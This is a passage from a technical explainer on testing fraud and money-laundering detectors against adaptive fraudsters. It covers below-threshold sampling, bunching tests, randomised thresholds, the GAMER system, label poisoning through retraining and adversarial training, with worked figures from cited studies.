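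Some cases will stay unresolved because the cardholder doesn't answer or can't remember. The tester can calculate the result twice, counting these cases first as fraud and then as legitimate, and report both figures. If customers later dispute payments that investigators cleared, the tester can use those disputes to help estimate how many frauds the investigators miss.

### From a sample to a decision

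Finding 36 frauds in 300 payments gives a rate of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.8% to 16.2%. In a band of 3,404 payments, that interval corresponds to about 300 to 550 frauds. The estimate applies only to this band in this period. One group may be responsible for most of the frauds, and it could stop or change its method next week.

To decide whether to move the threshold, the bank needs to know what fraud rate makes an alert worthwhile. If a missed fraud costs as much as $c$ false alerts, flagging a band pays when its fraud rate is above

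$$p^* = \frac{1}{1 + c}.$$

The example uses $c$ = 68 throughout, so the break-even rate is 1.45%, and the whole interval is far above it. Lowering the threshold to 2.226 would add about seven false alerts for each fraud caught, while the existing alerts include about 49 false alerts for each fraud. On these figures, the bank should lower the threshold, or at least send the band for review. But this comparison only accounts for current fraud. The retraining example showed that fraudsters would move below the new threshold too, so the bank would have to sample again after the change.

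A clean sample is harder to interpret. If investigators find no fraud in $n$ random cases, the 95% upper limit on the fraud rate $p$ is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If investigators check 300 cases and find no fraud, the fraud rate could still be about 1%, or 34 frauds in a band of 3,400 payments. That is below the break-even rate of 1.45%, so this bank could keep its threshold. If a missed fraud cost as much as 200 false alerts, the break-even rate would be 0.5%, and the bank would need about 600 cases without fraud to reach the same conclusion. It makes sense to calculate the sample size from the break-even rate before investigating any cases.

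Below-the-line testing also can't find frauds that score far below the threshold. Of the 796 frauds that the bank approves after fraudsters adapt, 392 score below 2.226. Most of these scored that low before fraudsters adapted too, because the model never detected them. Fraudsters who can't tell where the threshold is may also stay well below it. An occasional random sample of all approved payments would cover these cases, but it would need to be very large because fraud is so rare.

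### Counting without investigating

A tester can also look for bunching, which means an unusually large number of transactions just under a threshold. This only requires counting them. If a strip contains $O$ payments and the tester expected $E$, the excess in standard deviations is roughly

$$z = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E}}.$$

In the running example, the bank would expect 3,039 payments between 2.226 and 2.326 based on the model, but there are 3,404. The excess of 365 is about 6.6 standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. The test doesn't require labels, so the bank can run it every day without waiting for disputes.

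The test needs a lot of data. With 10,000 payments instead of a million, the expected count is about 30, the excess is between 3 and 4, and $z$ is only 0.7. The share of frauds is the same, but $z$ grows with the square root of the volume. At this fraud rate, reaching three standard deviations takes about 205,000 payments. A small bank would do better to investigate all 34 payments in the strip. It would find about four frauds where it expected 0.4, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand.

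The expected count is the weak point of the test. If it comes from an earlier set of a million payments, it has its own random error, and the 6.6 falls to about 4.5. The earlier set may also come from a different season or mix of customers. A tester could instead average the strips on either side, but the frauds moved down from above the threshold, so the strip just above it contains fewer payments than usual. Fitting a smooth curve to strips further away avoids this problem, provided the real distribution is smooth.

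Counts near a threshold often jump for reasons unrelated to fraud. A random forest in which 100 trees each vote yes or no can give only 101 different scores, so a narrow band may contain one of these scores or none, and its count will jump accordingly. Transaction amounts cluster at round numbers because people prefer them. American banks report cash transactions of *more than* \$10,000, so a deposit of exactly \$10,000 is just on the unreported side, but the border order covers transactions of \$1,000 *or more*, so exactly \$1,000 is on the reported side. A tester who includes deposits of exactly \$10,000 in the band below the threshold might find a large excess that has nothing to do with structuring.

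One remedy is to run the same test where there is no threshold, for example at \$8,000 and \$12,000, or on scores from before the bank adopted its current threshold. If similar excesses appear there, the one at the threshold isn't good evidence of adaptation. A tester who checks many strips should also expect false alarms, since about one in 50 will exceed two standard deviations by chance.

A bunching test can't show which payments are fraudulent. In the example, 88% of the payments in the strip are legitimate, so blocking all of them would harm many honest customers. The test is best used to decide where to send investigators.

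### What supervisors ask

National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* describes new requirements for anti-money-laundering programmes that FinCEN proposed in April 2026. A bank would have to test its programme independently, using objective criteria, to check whether it has implemented the programme and given it enough resources. An outside firm or the bank's own staff could do the testing, but generally not the officer in charge of the programme or anyone who reports to that officer. The bank would also have to direct more attention to higher-risk customers and activities. According to the article, FinCEN doesn't expect an effective programme to prevent every minor misuse.

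These requirements are general, so a bank has to work out what they mean for its threshold. A below-the-line test could supply objective criteria if the bank fixed the band, the sample size and the break-even rate in advance. For the test to be independent, someone outside the team that chose the threshold would have to draw the sample and judge the result. The tolerance for minor misuse is also consistent with a break-even rate above zero, although FinCEN may weigh missed laundering differently from the bank. Most of the harm from laundering falls on people outside the bank, so a bank that counted only its own losses would set $c$ too low.

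The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on model risk doesn't cover deterministic rules, which generate many anti-money-laundering alerts. A bank that tests only the models the guidance covers could go years without examining the thresholds in its rules, such as $9,000 in cash in one day.

### Labelling from the highest score down

Yeh and colleagues recommend a different way to use investigators' time, which they call sorted rejection labelling. The bank first decides what share of all its cases it is willing to reject by mistake. Investigators then label recent cases from the highest risk score down, and stop when they have found the permitted number of honest customers. The score at which they stop becomes the threshold.

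For a limit of 0.1% in a million cases, they stop after finding 1,000 honest customers. In the running example, before anyone adapts, they reach this point at a score of about 3.09 and have also found about 278 frauds. This takes about 1,278 labelled cases, while finding that many frauds in a random sample would take about 278,000.

The threshold's other test uses a separate collection of known attacks, sorted by type. The bank measures the share that scores above the threshold. Persona usually releases a model if it catches at least 40% of the targeted attacks at a limit of 0.01%, 60% at 0.1%, or 80% at 1%. The model in the running example would fail at 0.1% and 1%, with recall of 28% and 57%. These pass marks come from Persona's work on selfies that customers take to prove their identity, and a payment system might need very different ones. The paper claims lower labelling costs and more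 consistent results but doesn't report measurements of either.

This method works better than ordinary precision when fraudsters give up. An attack stays in the collection after criminals stop using it, so catching it still counts in the model's favour, and nobody withdraws the model for having driven criminals away. The limit on false rejections also depends mainly on honest customers, who have little reason to change their behaviour.

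But the measured capture rate is steady partly because the attacks in the collection don't adapt. An attack that fraudsters have altered to score just under the threshold enters the collection only after somebody finds it, and the labelling always stops at the threshold. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated attackers aim for middling scores because the method focuses on the highest ones, though they give no figures for how often this happens. They are exploring ways to combine many weak signals from different models, but they expect such a system to be complicated to maintain.

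A random sample from below the threshold would find some of these attacks much sooner, and the bank could add them to the collection. In the running example, with a limit of 1%, after the fraudsters adapt, investigators working down from the top would label about 10,200 cases and find 204 frauds. They would stop just before the band that contains 404 more. Labeling another 300 cases chosen at random from that band would add about 3% to their work.

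## Changing the system and testing it again

If the bank lowers the alert threshold because it finds so much fraud just below it, fraudsters will stop just below the new threshold, as the retraining example showed. Rescoring payments that the bank has already recorded doesn't account for this change in behavior. In the running example, lowering the threshold from 2.326 to 2.226 raises recall on those payments from 20.4% to 60.8%.

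| Frauds used in the test | Recall, threshold 2.326 | Recall, threshold 2.226 |
|---|---|---|
| From before anyone adapted | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| Recorded after fraudsters adapted to 2.326 | 20.4% | 60.8% |
| By fraudsters who have adapted to the threshold in use | 20.4% | 23.4% |

Only the bottom row measures the remedy's long-term effect. Measuring it requires the attacker in the second test to know about the remedy.

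This rule comes from research on image classifiers and similar models. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, each meant to stop altered inputs from fooling a model. Nearly all the designers had already tested their defence with adaptive attacks, which are built to beat a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen, and they reduced most of the defended models to the accuracy of an undefended one. Some designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had given the attack the wrong goal, so even an attack that fully achieved it might not have fooled the model.

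The successful attacks used well-known techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, but no single attack worked against every defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test. A bank that changes its system and then reruns its first attack unchanged is repeating the designers' mistake.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners Take All, makes a neural network's output change in sudden jumps so that an attacker can't follow its gradient. Inputs that fool the network may still exist, and a search that doesn't use gradients may find them. Fraud detectors built from decision trees have no useful gradients either, so a failed gradient attack is poor evidence that they are robust.

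The informed attacker has the same cards, controllable features and costs as in the original threat model. The tester should also set the new system to the old system's false-positive rate and repeat the held-out test, because a change to the system can make it worse at detecting fraudsters who never adapt.

### Lowering the threshold or randomising it

If fraudsters adapt again after the threshold is lowered to 2.226, the system catches only about 30 more frauds per million payments than it did before the change, with about 100 more false alerts for each extra fraud caught. A missed fraud costs as much as 68 false alerts in this example, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only until the fraudsters adapt.

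A bank can lower the threshold only for certain payments, so that most honest customers aren't affected. Ali lowers it for transfers to accounts that score highly on PageRank, a measure of how central an account is in the payment network, and have an unusual ratio of incoming to outgoing links. In one example, the system flags a \$15 transfer because 250 links already lead to the receiving account, though a popular honest shop could also have 250 payers. Splitting a sum into smaller transfers wouldn't help a launderer here, but spreading it over more receiving accounts might, and Ali doesn't test that. Ali supports the lower threshold itself with two examples from simulated PaySim data.

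If the bank randomises the threshold, fraudsters can no longer rely on scoring just below it. Suppose the bank draws a threshold for each payment uniformly from the range 1.92 to 2.92, which keeps the false-positive rate at 1%. A fraudster who lowers a score in this range by 0.1 raises the chance of approval by 10 percentage points. On a €240 purchase, that increase is worth €24, which is also what the change costs a fraudster with a reach of 1. If the bank makes the range even slightly wider, these fraudsters lose money by lowering their scores.

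The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, with each range just wide enough to discourage fraudsters who would otherwise break even:

| Threshold | Nobody adapts | Reach of 1 | Reach of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.326 | 56.9% | 20.4% | 3.4% |
| Random, 1.92 to 2.92 | 53.1% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Random, 1.66 to 3.66 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 44.6% |

A range narrower than the fraudsters' reach gives little protection. A wider range protects against more determined fraudsters, but the bank sometimes draws a high threshold and approves a blatant fraud. Drawing thresholds at random also means that two honest customers who make the same purchase may get different decisions, and the bank's staff can't give either of them a good reason.

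These results assume that the thief gives up the same amount for every point off the score. In practice, a thief may be able to shop by day instead of by night without giving anything up, and will do so whatever the threshold. A thief will also give up more to get a more valuable purchase approved, and so can lower its score further. Thieves can also retry. A fraud that scores 2.326 has a 59% chance of approval under the narrower random threshold, but a 93% chance over three attempts if the bank draws a new threshold each time. The bank can instead draw one threshold per card and keep it for a month, so that a retry faces the same threshold and whatever the thief learns helps with only that card.

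For systems with random parts, Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the average result over many draws,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_{r_j}(x),$$

where $f_{r_j}(x)$ is the system's output for input $x$ under random draw $r_j$. A tester can score each possible purchase against, say, 1,000 draws and let the attacker choose the one with the highest expected profit. An attack tuned to a single draw may fail on the next one, which would make the system look safer than it is.

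### Features that cost more to fake

A bank can also reduce the fraudsters' reach by making the score harder to lower. If each point becomes twice as hard to remove, a reach of 1 falls to 0.5, and recall after adaptation rises from 20.4% to 37%, provided the model stays equally accurate.

Removing features that fraudsters can change cheaply often doesn't increase the amount of fraud caught, because those features can be informative. Suppose that removing them doubles the cost to fraudsters of lowering their score by one point, but also lowers the average fraud score from 2.5 to 2.2. At the same false-positive rate, recall falls from 56.9% to 45.0% against fraudsters who don't adapt and rises from 20.4% to 26.6% against those who do. The new model catches more fraud overall only if about two-thirds or more of fraudsters adapt.

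Hiding features can also help. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, hiding the aggregated features protected the random forest but not the neural network, so a bank has to measure the effect on its own model.

New customers lack many of the features that are hard to fake, such as an old account or a long payment history. A bank that relies more heavily on these features will probably flag more new customers, so it should measure their false-positive rate separately.

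### GAMER's random choice of features

Tan and colleagues combine costly features with randomness in a system called GAMER, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They treat each feature as a separate game in which the fraudster decides whether to falsify the feature and the detector decides whether to use it. Falsifying costs $C$ in either case, but it earns the fraudster an extra $\Delta U$ only if the detector uses the feature. If the detector uses it with probability $p$, falsifying stops being profitable when $p\,\Delta U = C$. GAMER therefore uses the feature with probability

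$$p = \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\Delta U}\right).$$

If a feature costs more to falsify than the fraudster could gain, the detector always uses it.

The paper illustrates this with a toy game. On one feature, honest transactions have a mean of −1 and frauds a mean of 1, both with a variance of 1.5. A detector that flags everything above zero misses 20.71% of frauds. For \$4, a fraudster can change the distribution of frauds to a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2.5, and the detector then misses 37.59%. If the detector ignores this feature and relies on others, it misses 25%. A successful fraud earns \$50, so the fraudster's expected profits are:

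| | Fraudster falsifies | Fraudster doesn't falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Detector ignores the feature | \$8.50 | \$12.50 |
| Detector uses the feature | \$14.80 | \$10.36 |

Falsifying a feature that the detector uses adds $50 \times (0.3759 - 0.2071) = 8.44$ dollars before the \$4 cost. The formula gives $p = 4/8.44 = 0.474$, at which the fraudster expects about \$11.48 whether or not they falsify a feature.

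The paper gives different values, 0.4515 and \$11.342, which can't be an equilibrium. If the detector used the feature with probability 0.4515, the fraudster would earn \$11.34 by falsifying it and \$11.53 by leaving it alone, so a sensible fraudster would never falsify it. The mistake hardly affects the argument. Against a detector that always used the feature, the fraudster would falsify it every time and earn \$14.80. With the corrected probability, the fraudster earns 22% less and falsifies it about a quarter of the time.

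Randomising is worse for the bank if nobody falsifies the feature. A detector that always used the feature would then limit the fraudster to \$10.36, compared with \$11.48 for the randomised one.

To avoid losing accuracy on ordinary fraud, GAMER runs two models. The Completer uses every feature. The Selector trains and runs with features masked at random, each one staying visible with its own probability $p$. GAMER combines them in three steps:

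1. If the Completer flags the transaction, GAMER flags it.
2. Otherwise, GAMER computes the gap between the two scores, $\kappa = |S_{\text{Selector}} - S_{\text{Completer}}|$, and compares it with a cutoff that only a small share of training transactions exceed, such as 5%.
3. If the gap is above the cutoff, GAMER treats the transaction as falsified and follows the Selector. If not, it approves the transaction.

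The reasoning is that falsified features should fool the Completer more than the Selector. But this design can only add to the Completer's alerts. With a 5% cutoff, about 50,000 honest payments in a million would go to the Selector, and if it flagged one in ten, the bank would have about 5,000 more false alerts. The main results use F1 and AUC, so a bank would need to compare recall at an equal false-positive rate before adopting the system.

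### What GAMER achieved

On the European card data, Tan and colleagues simulated a fraudster who spends a fixed budget on falsifying features. They compared GAMER with an undefended neural network and with several forms of adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data with their correct labels. The adversarial training shown here used a quick, one-step attack, and it was the best of the alternatives at the largest budget. The results are F1 scores:

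| Attack budget | Undefended | Adversarial training | GAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

GAMER performs much better than the undefended model, but it beats adversarial training by only 0.04 at a budget of 500. Most of the features are anonymised components that no thief could falsify individually, and the researchers assigned their costs at random.

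GAMER was given the fraudster's costs and budget, but this advantage may not matter much. On the IEEE-CIS data, errors of up to 300% in the costs lowered the average F1 by only 6.5%. A detector that used each feature with a probability of 50% came within 1.73% of GAMER's F1 on the card data, although the gap reached 16.43% on the IEEE-CIS data. Random masking may therefore provide much of the benefit even when the probabilities are wrong. The paper doesn't describe an attack that averages over the random masks, so these experiments fall short of the test that Tramèr and colleagues recommend.

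The experiment on the partner company's data used transactions with 302 features. The company's security experts sorted the features by how hard they are to falsify, and set relative costs of \$81, \$72.25 and \$42.25 against a profit of \$100. The probabilities in the paper are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65, which are the square roots of the values obtained by dividing the costs by \$100 (0.81, 0.72 and 0.42). The formula gives these square roots if $\Delta U = \sqrt{100\,C}$, as the simulations assume.

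Over the two months that included the January 2023 attack, GAMER raised F1 by about 24%, from 0.534 to 0.666 with LightGBM (a tree-based model) and from 0.550 to 0.683 with TabNet (a neural network). The paper's higher headline figure, an average gain of 67.5%, comes from a day-by-day comparison with the Completer. Three of the four kinds of adversarial training made TabNet worse.

The difference probably comes from the averaging. In the invented example below, each model raises 250 alerts a day and there are 250 frauds a day, so F1 equals the share of frauds caught:

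| | Completer | GAMER | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 200 of 250 | 205 of 250 | 2.5% |
| Day of heavy attack | 60 of 250 | 140 of 250 | 133% |
| Average of the two daily gains | | | 68% |
| Both days pooled | 260 of 500 | 345 of 500 | 33% |

On a day when the Completer does very badly, a moderate improvement is a very large percentage gain that can dominate the average. The pooled score counts every fraud equally, so it is a better guide to how much more fraud GAMER would catch.

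The main objection to both figures is that the fraudsters in the January data had adapted to the company's old detector and had never faced GAMER. Testing GAMER on their transactions is like rescoring recorded frauds after lowering the threshold, which gave 60.8% in the running example when the true long-run figure was 23.4%.

Tan and colleagues report that GAMER raised fraudsters' estimated costs by roughly 20% when the company put it into use, that daily attack attempts fell by 10–20%, and that regulatory data confirm a shift of attackers to other payment platforms. The theory predicts this response. But some of the researchers work for Ant Group, and they neither provide a comparison group nor explain how the attempts were counted. If the company counted only the attempts it noticed, better evasion would also have lowered the number. And moving fraud to another platform benefits the company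 but not that platform's customers.

### Giving the attacker less feedback

A bank can slow down attackers who learn from its decisions by showing the same message for every decline, limiting retries, or delaying the outcome. It can't hide an approval for long, because the thief receives the goods. These measures also affect honest customers. Someone who has mistyped an expiry date can correct it only if the message mentions the error, and holding every transfer for an hour would inconvenience far more customers than fraudsters.

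The simulated attacker in the FRAUD-RLA experiments received only approvals and declines, so vaguer decline messages would not have affected it. A limit of 300 attempts would not have protected the neural network, which let most of the first 300 frauds through.

In the simulation by Ni and colleagues, launderers watched which accounts the authorities froze and adapted. This reduced the area under the precision-recall curve by 1.2% for a policy that gives strong weight to early warnings, compared with 13.7% for a fixed threshold. The launderers also adapted less under the early-warning policy, splitting transfers by a factor of 1.2 and making them 91% as often as before. However, under every policy they tried to infer a threshold from the frozen accounts, a strategy suited to a fixed threshold. Launderers who knew about the early-warning policy might have tried to infer something else.

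Their theory doesn't show that a longer delay helps. It assumes that launderers see each freeze after a delay $\delta$, and the limit that it places on the system's regret over $T$ periods includes the term

$$\delta\,T\,(1-\gamma)^2,$$

where a value of $\gamma$ closer to 1 represents a stronger commitment to early warnings. This term grows with the delay. For any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, it also grows in proportion to time, just as regret does under a fixed threshold, though it may grow much more slowly.

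In the second test, the attacker should know the new feedback policy and receive exactly the messages a customer would get, when a customer would get them. The tester should also let the attacker use other clues, such as whether the shop sends the goods.

### When missed frauds become training data

Frequent retraining shortens how long an attacker's knowledge stays useful, but it can also train the model to treat successful frauds as legitimate, because undisputed payments enter the training data as genuine. If the bank in the running example retrains before any disputes arrive, its records will contain no fraud in the band just below the threshold, so the new model will learn to give low fraud scores to the payments that are now the riskiest.

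*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Politecnico di Milano, simulated an attacker who exploits this. The attacker has malware on the devices of 30 customers of an Italian bank and can see their past transfers. For each victim, the attacker prepares transfers that resemble the victim's usual amounts and times, and tests them on a surrogate model. If the surrogate flags a transfer, the attacker lowers the amount until it passes or is too small to be worth stealing. The attacker then submits the transfers, waits for the bank to retrain, and tries larger amounts.

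A missed fraud helps this attacker by giving the next model a wrong label and by becoming part of the victim's history. Suppose a victim has made five transfers averaging €400. A missed fraud of €1,000 raises the average to €500. If the next fraud is for €1,750, it is 3.5 times the average instead of 4.4 times.

Over two months, attackers with little or no knowledge of the detector stole between €42,000 and €388,000, even though the bank detected the attack on 53% to 91% of the victims. The amount they stole each week grew by between 21% and 128% on average, depending on the detector and the attacker's strategy.

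Paladini and colleagues assume that the bank protects a victim only after its detector flags a fraud. At the top of the range, victims lost about €13,000 each on average, and many would surely have noticed and complained within two months. Their complaints would have stopped the thefts and corrected the labels, so the simulation probably overstates the losses.

It's also unclear how much of the growth came from retraining. The attackers planned to steal larger amounts over time anyway, and the study compares weekly with fortnightly retraining but not with a detector that never retrains. The two schedules generally gave similar results, but an attacker with full knowledge of a neural network stole €461,000 to €555,000 with fortnightly retraining and €729,000 to €914,000 with weekly retraining. The planted frauds made up about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transfers, which may be too few to change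 a model much. The victims' altered histories may have mattered more than the wrong labels.

A tester can separate these effects by running the same attack three times, once without retraining, once with retraining on labels as the bank would receive them, and once with retraining on correct labels. The difference between the two retrained runs is the harm done by wrong labels. If it is large, the bank can wait for disputes before it trains on a payment, though this makes its model less up to date. It can also add labels from random reviews and below-the-line testing, which include frauds the detector approved.

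### Adversarial training

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) calls adversarial training one of the few defences that kept any advantage against adaptive attacks, though it generally performs poorly. Guo and colleagues found that it made Taobao's detector more robust. The main weakness of adversarial training is that the model learns to resist only the attacks used in training. Tramèr and colleagues warn that if the training attack often fails to find evasive inputs, the model won't resist a stronger attack.

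Paladini and colleagues adapted the method to bank transfers. They took genuine transfers and kept the amount and time, which a careful thief can copy, but changed details such as the receiving account and the internet connection. Then they recomputed the aggregated features, kept the altered transfers that fooled the detector, labelled them as fraud and retrained. The table gives the money stolen by attackers who went for large amounts early, in thousands of euros, before and after this remedy:

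| Detector | No knowledge of the detector | Full knowledge, including the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning (random forest plus a neural network) | 63 → 55 | 280 → 210 |
| Logistic regression | 239 → 36 | 871 → 361 |
| Neural network | 273 → 151 | 488 → 375 |
| Random forest | 65 → 4 | 347 → 127 |
| Support vector machine | 350 → 31 | 1,029 → 162 |
| XGBoost | 265 → 0 | 468 → 146 |

After the remedy, fully informed attackers still stole €146,000 from customers protected by XGBoost, although a test that used only attackers without knowledge would have made the model look safe. The informed attackers' evasion rate was again 100% by construction, so the money stolen is the better measure. Across all the strategies, the remedy reduced the amount stolen by 18% to 84%.

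Standard adversarial training from image research did much less. When Paladini and colleagues tried it on the neural network, the average amount stolen rose by 13% when the attackers knew nothing about the detector and fell by 6% when they knew everything. Changing realistic details of a transfer appears to matter more than adversarial training in general.

The remedy also raised the number of false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. In the running example, that would be about 1,300 to 8,300 more false alerts per million payments. Lowering the threshold would also have stopped some attacks, so part of the improvement may come from flagging more transfers. Repeating the attack with each detector set to its old false-positive rate would show how much.

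Even the fully informed attackers kept to their original plan, using the new detector to check their transfers but not to look for a kind of fraud that the training had left out. The artificial frauds all imitated a thief who logs in from another device with a different internet connection. An attacker with malware on the victim's device could instead redirect a transfer that the victim had started, which would come from the victim's own connection. Paladini and colleagues included such frauds in their ordinary data but not among the artificial frauds, so they would be a good starting point for a second test.
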